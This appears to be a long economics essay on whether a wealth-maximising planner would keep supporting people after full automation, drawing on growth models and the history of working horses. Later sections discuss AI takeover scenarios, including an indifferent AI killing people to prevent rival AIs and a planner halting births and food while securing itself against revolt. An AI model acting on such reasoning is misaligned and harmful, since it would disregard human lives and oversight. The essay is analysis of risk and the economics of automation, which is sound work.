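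In an earlier post, Tabarrok relied more on history. He says workers have received 50% to 60% of output for at least 200 years, although machines have taken over almost everything that people did in 1800. This is good evidence against the idea that automation in general makes workers poorer, but weaker evidence about full automation. In Restrepo's model, wages keep up with output only as long as some bottleneck work needs people, so a steady share over the past two centuries is what we would expect before that work is automated.

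The economist Philip Trammell finds that full automation reliably lowers wages under two conditions: machines must be close to perfect substitutes for people, and the economy must have decreasing returns to scale, which means that doubling labour and equipment less than doubles output. A fixed supply of land would cause this. If doubling both inputs does double output, wages have no clear tendency to rise or fall if machines are perfect substitutes, and they rise if machines are imperfect substitutes. Barnett replied that Trammell's conditions were almost exactly those in his own article.

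Trammell and Barnett seem to differ mainly in emphasis, and both could be right about the periods they are considering. Trammell thinks constant returns are a reasonable approximation near present conditions, because only a small share of output now goes to pay for natural resources. Barnett is thinking of an economy that has grown so much that this share is no longer small.

Trammell also describes how wages could fall without a shortage of land. Suppose equipment can either help human workers or produce things by itself, and the second use improves much faster. Owners will move equipment to the second use, leaving workers with fewer and fewer tools. In his example, wages then fall towards zero.

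Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, found that wages could rise forever if there were always enough tasks too complex to automate, but that they collapse once machines can do everything. Scarce resources such as minerals worsen the outcome. Trammell disputes their calculation of how low wages would settle. The result depends on which features of today's economy one holds constant while machines become perfect substitutes for workers, and he sees no particular reason for their choice.

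People often ask why anyone would hire them if a robot could do their job for the price of a kilowatt-hour of electricity. Trammell answers that, with constant returns, the kilowatt-hour would itself have become very valuable, so the owner of the power station would earn a lot from it at no cost to the worker. That is a fair answer about wages, but the planner also has to count what people consume. They use electricity, and they eat food from land that could generate it. If a kilowatt-hour can do a day's work, a planner who heats someone's bedroom with it gives up a day's work.

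### How much machine work a person displaces

Carl Shulman, who studies how an economy run by advanced AI might develop, has estimated how much machine work the available energy could support. About 2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight reach the top of the Earth's atmosphere, roughly ten thousand times the power humanity uses now. Capturing 5% to 10% of it would provide about a million watts per person.

A human brain runs on about 20 watts and the whole body on about 100. If engineers could make computers and robots as efficient as biology, one person's share of this energy could run 50,000 artificial equivalents of a human brain, or 10,000 human-sized robots. Shulman compares this with skilled workers who earn $100 an hour. A machine that worked every hour of the year at that rate would earn $876,000, so 50,000 would earn about $44 billion. Wages would fall with so many new workers, so nobody would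 pay that much, but the figure gives an idea of the amount of work involved.

People use much more energy than their bodies need. If an artificial brain ran on 20 watts, the 100 watts that a body uses could instead run five of them. Today's average energy use per person, about 2,000 watts, could run a hundred. Current hardware needs far more than 20 watts. Shulman estimates that an Nvidia H100 chip can do about as much computation as a brain, and the chip draws around 700 watts, so a person still uses less energy than the chip if we count only what the body needs.

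Better hardware would change that. One commenter on Tabarrok's earlier post suspected that AGI would reduce the cost of new AI systems faster than the cost of supporting people, because there are harder limits on how cheaply a person can live.

Growing food also takes far more energy than the 100 watts it supplies, because crops capture only a small part of the sunlight that falls on them. A solar farm on the fifth of a hectare (2,000 square metres) that feeds one islander might average 10 watts per square metre, or 20,000 watts. That would power about 28 H100s, or a thousand artificial brains at 20 watts each.

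With chips as scarce as they are now, the planner would gain far fewer than a thousand workers by covering an islander's potato field with solar panels, because it would have few chips to run on the extra power. A single H100 costs tens of thousands of dollars, far more than a fifth of a hectare of ordinary farmland. If robots learned to make chips cheaply, land and power would run short first, and feeding one person would mean giving up most of what those thousand artificial brains could produce.

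## Working out the planner's best course over many years

So far the comparison has treated a person's upkeep and product as if both fell on the same day, but the upkeep usually comes first. An islander who digs a drain in March has been eating since the last harvest, and in the meantime the planner could have put those resources into machines.

### The reinvestment test

Suppose that keeping a worker alive takes 0.5 units now, and that the worker's product, 0.6 units, arrives a year later. (The small calculations in this section are illustrations.) If machines grow by 30% a year, the same 0.5 units put into machines would become 0.65. The planner ends the year 0.05 units richer without the worker, so it stops feeding them even though they produce 0.1 units more than they consume.

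When upkeep comes a year before the product, the planner therefore keeps a person only if

w ≥ s × (1 + g)

where g is the yearly rate at which wealth grows when all of it goes back into machines. If g were zero, this would be the same comparison as before. At 30%, a person has to return 1.3 times their upkeep. The length of the delay matters too. If the worker's product arrived after six months, the planner would compare 0.6 with 0.57 and keep them.

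Islanders who each add 16 units a year and need 15 in upkeep would pass the earlier comparison. But if their upkeep has to be provided a year before they produce anything, and the island's machines grow by 10% a year, each islander would need to add 16.5 units, so they narrowly fail.

Planning further ahead doesn't help the workers, because growth multiplies a worker's product and the machines' product by the same factor and so never turns a loss into a gain. It does make each loss larger. The 0.05 units that the planner loses by keeping the first worker for a year would have grown to about 7 units by the twentieth year.

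*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) defines "explosive" growth as more than 30% a year, far above anything rich countries have known. In one of its models, technology doesn't improve, but investment can add machine workers just as it adds factories. The economy then grows by more than 30% a year if a machine that does one person's work costs less than $150,000 in an economy that invests all its output, or less than about $15,000 in one that invests a fifth. Erdil and Besiroglu put the actual cost at roughly $15,000, using hardware prices at the time and a very uncertain estimate of how much computing a brain does. A planner who reinvests nearly everything could therefore pass 30% even if machine workers cost several times as much. Erdil and Besiroglu think the chance of widespread automation and explosive growth this century is about even.

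### Von Neumann's model

In an economy with many goods, the growth rate g depends on how well the whole set of industries can reproduce itself, because making machines takes steel and making steel takes machines. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find g in a paper he first presented at Princeton in 1932.

*A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (von Neumann, 1945, English version) describes an economy as a list of processes, each of which uses up some goods and produces others one period later. A slightly worn machine counts as a different good from a new one. The problem is to choose how intensively to run each process so that the stocks of all goods grow together, in fixed proportions, as fast as possible. Each period's output of every good has to be at least 1 + g times the amount the processes used up, and the largest g that satisfies this for all goods at once is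 the economy's maximum growth rate.

Von Neumann's model represents people only by what they consume. He assumed that the necessities of life are inputs to the processes that employ workers, just as coal is an input to a furnace, and that all income beyond those necessities is reinvested in production. Peskin (2019) remarks in *Notes on Economic Growth and Price Equilibrium* that the model does not distinguish between producers and consumers.

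Here is a small economy of this kind, with two goods and three processes:

| Process | Uses | Produces a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Robot workshop | 10 machines | 13 machines |
| Staffed workshop | 10 machines and 3 units of food | 14 machines |
| Farm | 1 machine | 1 machine and 1 unit of food |

The crew of the staffed workshop appears in the table only as 3 units of food. Their workshop turns 10 machines into 14, which is growth of 40% a year, but the planner also has to put nearly 4 machines on a farm to feed them, and those make no new machines. Together, about 13.9 machines become 17.9, which is growth of 29% a year. The robot workshop grows by 30% without a farm, so a planner who wants the fastest growth runs only that and leaves the staffed workshop and the farm idle.

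Von Neumann also derived prices, and they lead to the same decision. In his solution the interest rate equals the growth rate, and nobody runs a process that makes a loss at that rate. At 30%, a farm that borrows one machine for a year has to return 1.3 machines' worth. It produces one unit of food and still has the machine, so the food must be worth at least 0.3 of a machine. At that price, the crew's food is worth 0.9 of a machine. The crew produce one machine more than the robots would have made with the same equipment, so they pass the same-day comparison. But they fail the reinvestment test, because 0.9 of a machine invested at 30% would have grown to 1.17.

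The planner prefers the robot workshop by only a thin margin. If that workshop made fewer than about 12.9 machines from its 10, the planner would instead run the staffed workshop and the farm, which would feed the crew.

Inventions can widen that margin. De Martino and Marsili, in *Typical properties of optimal growth in the Von Neumann expanding model*, studied large economies whose tables of inputs and outputs they filled with random numbers. When there were as many processes as goods, the fastest-growing economy left half of its processes unused. As they added processes, the unused fraction rose towards one. Real technologies are not random, and someone could still invent a process that employs people. But with each invention, the older processes, including those that need a farm to feed their workers, compete with more alternatives.

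*Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) applies the argument to firms that maximise their own growth. It describes an extreme case in which wages fall to the minimum that people need to survive and work. This holds only while human labour is competitive, and if it isn't, workers receive no goods.

*The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series of posts, estimates von Neumann's growth rate for a real economy from US government tables that track what 398 industries buy from one another. It assumes that robots and AI replace every worker but that production methods otherwise stay the same. With all output reinvested, the economy would double in about 1.2 years. After allowing for costlier mining, a switch away from fossil fuels and the time it takes to build things, the series estimates yearly growth of about 57% if plants run as they do now, and about 160%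 if every plant runs every hour of the week. At those rates, a person whose upkeep came a year before their output would have to produce between 1.6 and 2.6 times the value of that upkeep.

These estimates, like von Neumann's model, leave out any fixed supply of land. On an island, growth must eventually slow. As g falls towards zero, the reinvestment test becomes the simpler comparison of w with s again. This may not help the islanders much, because by then scarce land will have made their upkeep expensive.

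### The turnpike theorem

The planner wants as much wealth as possible at the horizon, valued by its own price list. In 1958 the economists Dorfman, Samuelson and Solow showed that, over a long enough period, the best way to achieve this is to grow in nearly von Neumann's proportions for most of that time. They compared the planner to a driver choosing whether to use a turnpike, or toll motorway. Side streets are best for a short trip, but on a long one the driver does better to go out of the way to reach the motorway, stay on it for most of the journey and leave it near the destination.

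According to the turnpike theorem, a planner with a distant horizon first moves towards the fastest-growing mix of goods, stays close to it most of the time, and turns to the goods it finally wants only near the end. Theorists have since relaxed many of the original assumptions. For example, Keeler (1970) worked out in *A Twisted Turnpike* how much of the theory still holds when production possibilities change over time.

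The planner's price list therefore has little effect until the last years of the plan. The planner who priced houses highly would spend decades building machines and cover the island with houses only at the end. One who counted sacks of grain would also build machines first and plough the land in the last few years, even though nobody would be left to eat the grain. Tsukui (1966), in *Turnpike Theorem in a Generalized Dynamic Input-Output System*, proved that shadow prices, which measure how much one more unit of a good would add to the planner's goal, also stay close to von Neumann's prices for most of the plan. During that time, the cost of feeding someone depends on how much growth the resources used for food could produce, and hardly at all on what the planner intends to own in the end.

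The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts such a planner in charge of today's US economy. The author notes that a planner told only to maximise growth "would stop producing essential goods and services". The author therefore adds a rule that fixes consumption at its current level, which is why people in the model still eat.

### A tiny share can feed a fixed number

The theorem concerns proportions, so it doesn't establish that there are no people on the turnpike. If 1,000 islanders live in an economy that keeps doubling, their share of output approaches zero while they eat as much as ever. A path with 1,000 people and a path with none can therefore both be close to von Neumann's.

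In the American calculation, for example, consumption is fixed, and the share of output that the planner invests passes 60% by the second year and approaches 90% by the fourth. By then, people consume as much as they did at the start, but this takes little more than a tenth of output, and the economy still approaches its maximum growth rate.

People can pass the test even while their share of output shrinks. Human populations grow by a few per cent a year at most, whereas von Neumann assumed that labour could expand without limit. If the stock of machines grows by 30% a year, people's share of output has to fall, even if each person adds ten times their upkeep.

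The planner therefore keeps only the people who individually pass the reinvestment test. At 10% growth, the ten skilled islanders imagined earlier, who each add 20 units, would still pass, and supporting them would take a negligible share of output. The other 990 would fail, even though supporting them would also have taken only a very small share.

The same reasoning shows that the planner gains little by letting the islanders die. Keeping all 1,000 alive leaves it 11,000 units a year worse off. At 10% growth, losing that much every year for ever is like starting with 110,000 fewer units of equipment, out of the roughly 5 million that correspond to the island's output of 500,000. Wealth at any distant date would be 2.2% lower, and the planner would reach any given level of wealth about twelve weeks later.

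### Who would buy the output?

A common objection is that an economy cannot grow without customers. If people have no wages, they cannot buy anything, and firms have no reason to produce.

In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economist Imas works out when this could happen. He begins with an island of 100 workers and 10 owners who eat only fish and coconuts. Each owner wants only ten of each a day. When machines take over the fishing and harvesting, the workers earn nothing and so buy nothing. The owners still want only 200 items a day between them, so machines that could produce 10,000 are mostly idle.

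In his numerical example, workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar they receive and owners spend 20 cents. Labour's share of income falls from 60% to 5%, and prices fall by 30%. Because the owners already have nearly everything they want, lower prices barely increase their spending, and GDP falls by almost 48%.

That version of the model has no investment, but owners could use the money they don't spend to buy new machines, and ordering a machine creates demand just as ordering a fish does. Imas adds investment and finds that output can still collapse if interest rates cannot fall far enough. To keep output at its old level, investment would have to rise from 15% of output to more than half. If firms don't see enough profitable projects at the lowest possible interest rate, output falls to about 37% of its old level. Imas doubts that advanced AI will shrink the economy, because automation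 would probably be gradual, people tend to find new things to want, and governments would respond before output fell that far.

So the objection applies only to a market whose owners want neither more goods nor more machines. If enough of them want to expand, they can keep ordering equipment from one another. Korinek's *Humans, AIAs, and the Return of Malthus* (2018) includes a "well-functioning economy where machines produce solely for machines" as one possible outcome, and he calls it a fallacy that people are necessary to provide demand. A speaker in *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), a conversation with Imas and Trammell, describes much of such an economy as a closed loop. People want some of the goods the machines make, but the machines have no use for a coffee from a human barista.

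Even when demand is weak, no single firm has much reason to keep employing people it does not need. A firm that paid idle workers to support demand would get back only the small part of their wages they spent on its own products. Governments have a better reason to give people money because they care about total spending.

None of this affects the planner, who doesn't sell anything. Machines on Imas's island sit idle for lack of customers, but the planner would use them to make more machines. Imas also takes a slower problem from a model by Benzell and colleagues, in which low wages leave young people with less to save for retirement, so investment falls and the stock of equipment shrinks. The planner avoids this problem too, because it does all the saving on its island.

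Economists sometimes overlook both problems in markets because of how they model households. Kotlikoff points out in *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?* that many growth models assume that households live forever and care about their descendants. In these models, people who lose their jobs to machines inherit enough to buy what the machines make. This supplies the missing buyers by assumption, without any argument that real families would leave such inheritances.

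The objection would be right about an economy with a different purpose. *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* (2026) defines the purpose of an automated economy as maximising what people consume, valued at the prices they pay. Only goods that consumers can buy then have prices, so an engine that factories use but never offer to consumers has none. As with Posner's measure, there would be nothing to maximise without people. Von Neumann's prices instead depend on what each good contributes to further production, so an engine keeps its value even if no people are left.

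### From the first robots to the turnpike

The planner starts off the turnpike, with an economy that people built for themselves, which has many restaurants and few factories that make machine tools. According to the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the US economy would need about four years to double its energy production after full automation, or 2.4 years if plants ran around the clock. Later doublings are much faster. The main obstacle at first is a shortage of industries that make equipment for other industries.

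This shortage of robot factories gives people some protection. The author estimates that a $30,000 robot could do work worth $260,000 a year at a wage of $30 an hour, and so pay for itself in about six weeks. Few people could produce as high a return on the resources that keep them alive. If the planner could turn food into robots at will, it would stop feeding people almost at once. But without enough robot factories, the fields and kitchens that support people have few better uses, so the planner gives up little by keeping people alive.

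One version of the calculation lets the planner dismantle existing buildings and equipment and reuse the parts. Even if nothing went to waste, this would bring forward the growth in energy production by a few months at most. Much of the country's surplus is housing, which is little help in building factories. These calculations never let consumption fall below today's level, so they don't show how much time the planner would save by cutting off food. But they suggest that the planner could not quickly convert much of what people use to other uses.

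The protection fades as machines multiply. In the same model there are about 20 million robots after four years and hundreds of millions after eight. The author counts each robot as four full-time workers, so 20 million would do the work of 80 million people, about half the US labour force. Office work could be automated faster. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* argues that, even if the first AGI cost as much as the workers it replaced, it would cost a fraction of that within a year.

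The planner would stop supporting some people before others. Retired people who produce nothing fail the test at any growth rate, and would have failed it before there were robots. Children come next, because they need years of upkeep before they produce anything. Suppose a child uses as much each year as an adult, starts work at 18 and works for 50 years, after which the planner stops supporting them. The next table shows the yearly product, as a multiple of yearly upkeep, needed to make it worthwhile to keep a working adult and to raise a child.

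| Machine growth rate | To keep a working adult | To raise a child from birth |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.03 | about 2 |
| 10% | 1.1 | about 6 |
| 30% | 1.3 | about 146 |

At 30%, a workforce that produced ten times its upkeep would be well worth keeping but far from worth replacing. If adults produced only twice their upkeep, the planner would keep feeding a child who had just turned 17 but not one who had just turned 16.

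The table assumes that a person's product and upkeep never change. If the planner expects machines to overtake people, births stop sooner. A child born less than 18 years before machines overtook people would never do any work that the planner wanted, so a planner who foresaw the date would allow no births for at least the last 18 years in which it still kept adults. For part of that time the schools would be empty, but the island might otherwise look prosperous, with everyone at work and well fed.

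People sometimes suggest a gentler course, in which the planner allows no more births but supports everyone already alive until they die. This would save little compared with keeping the population going. If the number of islanders fell evenly to zero over 60 years, and each still cost the planner 11 units a year, the planner would lose about five-sixths as much final wealth as if it had kept 1,000 people for ever. Most of the loss comes from the early years, because machines built then would have had the longest time to multiply. The strict planner would reject both courses, but for someone choosing between them, keeping the population for ever would increase the loss by only about a fifth.

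### A horizon that keeps moving

The planner counts its wealth at the horizon, T, and then does nothing with it. If T were ten years later, the planner would stay on the turnpike ten years longer. If there were no end date and growth never stopped, it would have no best plan, because it could always get a larger stock by waiting.

De Martino and Marsili note that most growth theory avoids this by valuing consumption along the way, so that people save now because someone will consume later. Telling a planner to build up wealth first and leave the enjoyment for later would achieve the same result only if the instruction set a date for the saving to end and required that people still be alive then. If the instruction mentioned only wealth, the planner would have no reason to keep alive the people meant to enjoy it.

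## Checking for reasons to keep people anyway

The strict planner has no reason to keep people alive for their own sake, but it might still keep some of them if that left it with more wealth at the horizon. Writers on the subject have suggested several reasons why it might. Reasons that work only because somebody cares about people, or because people have money to spend, don't count here because they belong to a different problem.

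### Tasks that people do more cheaply

Machines that can do every task may still need a lot of resources to do some of them. The ten islanders who each added 20 units a year were skilled at such a task, and the planner would keep them for as long as that skill stayed scarce.

Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, works out when this protection disappears. In his model, work consists of solving problems, and people become redundant, as horses did, only if three conditions all hold. First, AI must be able to tackle a problem without human involvement. Second, there must be more computing power than problems to use it on. Third, turning a messy need into a clearly defined new problem must cost at least as much as AI's attempt at solving it is worth. If computing power is scarce, an hour of human work keeps some value because it saves computing power.

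A planner who wants as many machines as possible will always have more problems to solve, because there is always another robot to build. Computing power would therefore stay scarce on the island, and human work would always be worth something. But Garicano's model leaves out the food people eat. Like comparative advantage, it gives a reason to expect a person's output to stay above zero, but not above what is needed to keep that person alive.

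Garicano's example is radiology. By 2017 software was beating radiologists on some benchmarks, yet demand for radiologists and their pay are now at record levels. He says this is because real patients vary in ways that the software handles badly, and because somebody has to be liable for mistakes. The variation would give the planner a reason to keep radiologists until machines could handle it, but liability wouldn't, since nobody on the island can sue the planner.

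### Common materials

People might also stay cheaper than machines because of the materials they are made of. In *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, Salvador Pueyo points out that human bodies use common elements that nature recycles, while most current machines use minerals that are running out. Recovering those minerals once they have scattered into the environment takes an enormous amount of energy. Pueyo therefore thinks people might keep jobs that don't need great strength or intelligence, even in an economy run by superintelligent firms. The large number of people already available would be another reason to employ them at first.

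This is a real exception, because it raises what a person adds to the stock. Suppose a robot doing one islander's work wears out a metal that no ship can replace, and recovering a year's loss from scrap takes energy worth 20 units. The islander's work already added 4 units by saving robot time, so it would now add 24, well above the islander's upkeep of 15. (The island calculations in this section are again illustrations.)

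The shortage might also lower people's upkeep. If the planner lacks the metal to build more robots, it has less need for the land and electricity that people use.

How long this would last depends on whether engineers can find a way round the shortage. If they found a way to recover the metal for 5 units, the islander's work would add only 9, and the planner would stop feeding the islander. Pueyo mentions several ways round the shortage, including machines made from more sustainable materials, hybrids of machines and organisms, and modified humans. The exception also covers only people who work, and it gives the planner no reason to feed the old or to give workers more than bare upkeep.

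### People as a backup

A planner who relied entirely on robots could lose everything to a single fault in their software. The planner might therefore keep people as a backup, to restart the machines.

Suppose that each year there is a small chance of a fault that would permanently stop every robot, making them worthless, unless people were there to repair them. Keeping all 1,000 islanders costs the planner 11,000 units a year. Without people, the fault would cost it equipment worth about 5 million units. A planner that maximises expected wealth would therefore do better keeping everyone than keeping no one if the yearly chance of the fault is above 0.22%, or about one in 450.

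A repair crew of 20 would use only 220 units a year, which is worthwhile if the chance is above about one in 23,000. So if 20 people can do the repairs, the planner keeps 20, plus however many children it needs to replace them. This protection could grow over time, because when the stock has doubled, the planner has twice as much to lose, and the crew uses no more than before if upkeep hasn't risen.

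But people would have to be better at the job than any other backup. Suppose the planner could instead switch off 20 robots of an older design, each worth 50 units, and lock them in a vault. At 10% growth, keeping a robot idle would cost 5 units a year, while an islander costs 11. The planner would then prefer people only as a backup against faults that would also stop the robots in the vault. And the islanders would have to survive the fault themselves, which would be difficult if robots grew their food and heated their houses.

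### The cost of a fight

People about to lose their food would probably resist. Brynjolfsson (2017) made this point in slides on why people might escape the fate of horses, quoting a remark he had made earlier with Andrew McAfee that "humans can revolt." Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, likewise thinks it unlikely that explosive industrial growth would kill people as a side effect while they did nothing.

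Feeding the islanders for ever reduces the planner's wealth as much as losing 2.2% of its equipment now. If a revolt would destroy more than that, the planner does better to keep feeding them. A thousand people who could reach the power station might well do that much damage.

People's power to do damage may not last, though. As robots multiply, the planner can guard the power station more easily, and it can wait to cut off food until a revolt would be easy to put down. It could also let the population shrink gradually by allowing no more births, which might provoke less resistance.

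The danger of a fight can also be a reason to kill people. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares considers an AI that is entirely indifferent to people. Humans who had built one such AI could build another, and the second might threaten the first. He thinks killing people would be easier for the AI than watching them closely enough to prevent this.

In a comment on the post, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agreed that a weak AI might kill people for this reason. He thought a very powerful one could protect itself from people using a negligible share of its resources. Another commenter added that even several AI guards per person would use few resources compared with the person's body. If that is right, people pose little danger to a powerful planner, which removes a reason to kill them but also most of the reason to keep feeding them.

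### Are people too cheap to remove?

Another argument is that people, even if they were no use, would use too few resources to be worth removing. The solar system is large, so a superintelligent AI could take nearly all of its energy and leave the Earth alone.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky calculates that the Earth covers about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the sky as seen from the Sun. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose that fraction of its energy if it left a gap for sunlight to reach us. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's fortune, which Yudkowsky puts at $170 billion, is about $77. Arnault could easily spare $77, but he won't send it to you unless he wants to.

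The same goes for the island, where keeping everyone lowers final wealth by 2.2%. Even if it lowered wealth by only a billionth, a planner who maximises wealth would still choose the plan without people. The size of the loss would matter only to a planner who had another goal to weigh against wealth.

Soares adds that an indifferent AI doesn't have to choose between the Sun and the Earth, because it can use both. It would have reason to use the Earth's living things if they contained more energy than it takes to get at them. By the same reasoning, the strict planner would leave people alone only where what they used was worth less than the effort of taking it. For example, it would have no reason to disturb people living on fish on a bare rock off the coast where robots could make nothing. On the main island, taking what people use would require no effort, because the planner would only have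 to stop sowing their food.

A planner with a limited goal would behave differently. If it wanted only 10 million units, it would gain nothing by taking the potato fields once those units were secure. Some people hope AI systems will have limited goals like this. Yudkowsky doubts it, partly because a company that built an AI content with one solar panel would consider it a failure and build a different one. Even if he is wrong, our planner wants as much wealth as possible, so it would never have enough.

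Christiano's main reply was that an AI would give up so little by sparing people that even a faint concern for them would be enough to make it do so. He guessed that it would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone, and that keeping the Earth habitable might delay its expansion by about a month. A trillionth of humanity's present resources is about $100 a year. Most societies would pay far more than that to protect the environment, or to respect gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He therefore thought it quite plausible that an AI would care enough about people to spare them.

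Soares replied that his post was only about an AI that doesn't care at all. He thinks that making an AI care even slightly, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as the whole problem of giving it good goals. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt compares how much an AI would have to give up to keep people alive through an industrial expansion with how strongly it wants to keep them alive.

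They disagree about what kind of AI people are likely to build, and the island can't settle that. There is less to argue about on the conditional question of what a given planner would do. The strict planner gives people no weight, so it wouldn't keep them alive even if doing so took little wealth. A planner that gave them a little weight might keep them all, though how much weight it would need depends on how much wealth that takes.

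### What happened to working horses

Horses are one well-documented case of workers whose owners had to feed them but could replace them with machines. The number of horses in the United States rose from 4.3 million in 1840 to 27.3 million in 1920, according to *You are not a horse* (Albrecht, 2026). By 1960 there were about 3 million farm horses and mules. That is a narrower count, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but according to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, the horse population had fallen 70% from its peak by 1950 and 85% by 1960.

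The economist Wassily Leontief was already using horses as a warning to human workers in 1966. The comparison is uncomfortable because earlier machines had created more work for horses. Some people expected canals to make most horses unnecessary, since a horse can pull about 50 times as much on a canal as on a road, but the amount of freight grew. Railways then destroyed the long-distance coach trade, and the 29 daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830 had fallen to one by 1833. But goods and passengers still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

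The internal combustion engine was different because it could eventually do nearly everything that horses did. Even so, replacing horses took decades. In 1940, most American farms still had horses or mules and no tractor, while only 5% had a tractor and no horses or mules.

*Learning (more) from horse employment history* uses an example to show why comparative advantage didn't save horses. A horse can plough one acre a day or move 5 ton-miles of freight (one ton-mile is one ton carried one mile). A tractor can plough five acres or move 50 ton-miles. If a farmer has three acres to plough, using the horse for one of them frees the tractor to move another 10 ton-miles. The farmer keeps the horse only if those 10 ton-miles earn more than the horse costs for the day. The planner makes the same calculation when comparing w with s.

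Better machines did make horses cheaper to feed. The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, which slowed the decline but didn't stop it. A commenter asked why the value of a horse's work would have fallen faster than the price of its food. The author's best guess was that a horse also needs a stable, a vet and the farmer's time, and that tractors made none of these cheaper. Another commenter thought horses might also have become less productive, because towns had rebuilt their roads for cars and there was nowhere left to tie up a horse. Islanders could likewise become less productive in a workshop laid out for robots.

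People can use better tools, which horses mostly couldn't. The author tried to allow for this with a formula. As in Trammell's example of workers who are left with fewer and fewer tools, equipment can either help people or produce things by itself:

Y = A_h × L^α × K_h^(1−α) + A_r × K_r

L is human labour, K_h is the equipment people work with, K_r is the equipment that runs without them, and A_h and A_r measure how good each technology is. The exponent α is usually about two-thirds. Wages hold steady only if A_h grows at least a third as fast as A_r.

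The planner's test is harder to pass, because upkeep rises as well. If a person's upkeep uses resources that could have gone into automatic equipment, s rises in proportion to A_r, and the ratio of w to s is proportional to (A_h/A_r)^(1/α). So w keeps up with s only if the technology that helps people improves as fast as the technology that replaces them. If the technology that helps people improves by 2% a year and automatic equipment by 10%, the ratio halves about every six years.

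Horses are also a useful check on some of the proposed exceptions. They too are made of common elements, they run on grass and they produce their own replacements, but farms still replaced them with machines. Cheaper hay only slowed their decline. Many horses stayed at work for another generation because they did some tasks better than tractors, until the tractors improved.

### Why some horses remained

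The horses' decline was gentler than it looks from the numbers. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* quotes the economic historians Olmstead and Rhode, who found that many farmers kept their old animals after buying machines, partly out of fondness. Of the 314,000 horses and mules that disappeared from American farms in 1940, federally inspected plants slaughtered 19,000, or 6%. That share rose later but never reached half. Much of the decline presumably happened because farmers stopped breeding replacements, which is also how the planner would begin.

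Today's horses mostly race, give rides or keep their owners company. *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, says horses survived mainly because people like them. It adds that there would be even fewer horses if people had a better substitute, such as an artificial horse that was cheaper and more fun to ride.

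The farmers kept their old horses even though it cost them money, because they cared about something other than wealth. A farmer who maximised wealth as strictly as our planner would have sold each horse as soon as it cost more than it earned.

### What people have that horses lacked

Brynjolfsson and McAfee, in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, discuss Leontief's comparison and think that people could avoid the horses' fate. In a passage quoted by DeLong (2015), in *Must-Read*, they note that people, unlike horses, can own capital and so can matter economically without any work to sell. They add that ownership of capital has always been very uneven and has recently become more so. People can also vote for policies that protect them.

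These are good reasons to expect a country with elections and private property to treat its people better than farmers treated horses. They don't apply on the island, because the planner owns everything and nobody votes.

Retraining is different, because it raises what a person produces. Tabarrok stresses that an engine was roughly 100 times better than a horse at every job, which left the horse nothing to specialise in, and that a horse can't drive a tractor. People can change jobs and learn to use new machines. The planner would retrain an islander whenever the extra product exceeded the resources used in retraining. But retraining helps only if there is a job in which the person would add more than their upkeep, and the planner has already looked for such a job when assigning everyone to their most useful work.

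Economists rely most on the remaining difference between horses and people. The money farmers and shippers saved by using engines went to people, who spent it on things horses couldn't provide. The money saved by using AI will also go to people, who may spend it on things other people make.

### Where the saved money goes

Albrecht argues that human work becomes worthless only if none of the money anyone spends pays for human work at any stage, whether making a coffee or delivering the beans. It isn't enough for AI to take over most jobs. If AI makes accounting cheaper, its customers will spend the money they save on something else, and that too would have to involve no human work.

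He thinks the evidence so far favours people. In 1929, most American consumer spending went on physical goods, and now about two-thirds goes on services, where workers receive a larger share of the income. He cites a study by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri in which rising incomes account for over 75% of such shifts and changing prices for much less. This matters because AI will make its own products cheaper, so if spending mainly followed low prices, it would move towards AI. He also reports experiments in which people paid 44% more for a human-made artwork if others couldn't have it, and 21% more for one made by AI.

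In *What will be scarce?*, Imas explains the pattern similarly. He argues that as people get richer, they want relationships, status and exclusivity from their purchases, as well as more commodities, and that these wants bring people back into production.

To show how extreme a collapse would have to be, Albrecht supposes that AI takes over 85% of the economy entirely. The other 15% of spending goes to things like elder care, surgery and live performance, in which at least 30% of the cost is human work. Workers then receive at least

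0.15 × 0.30 = 4.5%

of all income. That is a small share, but it could be a small share of a much bigger total. If workers receive 60% of income today, an economy a little over 13 times as large could pay them the same amount in total out of 4.5%.

The calculation is correct, but the 15% and the 30% are assumptions. Albrecht calls the result the lowest possible bound, which is true only if neither figure can fall further. He and Trammell disagree about whether either can.

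### Competition from new goods

Trammell had argued for the opposite conclusion six weeks earlier, in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), and Albrecht was partly answering him. Trammell starts by making the case for human work as strong as he can. Suppose that a person's satisfaction is

u = 10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the amount of machine-made goods they consume and L is the amount of human work. Machine-made goods can add up to 10 to their satisfaction and human work can add at most 1, so this person doesn't care very much about human work. But K can grow without limit, while there is only so much human work to go round. With 10 units of K and 1 of L, one more unit of human work is worth about 800 times as much to this person as one more unit of machine-made goods. At prices that reflect this, they spend about 99% of their income on human work.

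Trammell then explains why he doesn't expect this to happen. The formula treats everything machines make as more of the same thing. If Coke and 7Up were the only soft drinks, and the supply of 7Up grew without limit, people would spend a growing share of their soft-drink money on Coke. But companies invented hundreds of other drinks, and original Coca-Cola's share of American soda sales fell from over 50% in 1940 to under 20% today. Similarly, an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that singing would take up nearly the whole economy, since people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts. Today we spend almost nothing on singers, because we can buy cars and telephones instead.

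Human-made goods also take time to enjoy. Trammell says he would pay not to watch most films, even most of those he would somewhat enjoy, because they take time away from other things. If machines offered much better ways to spend an evening, people might skip even a free concert by human musicians.
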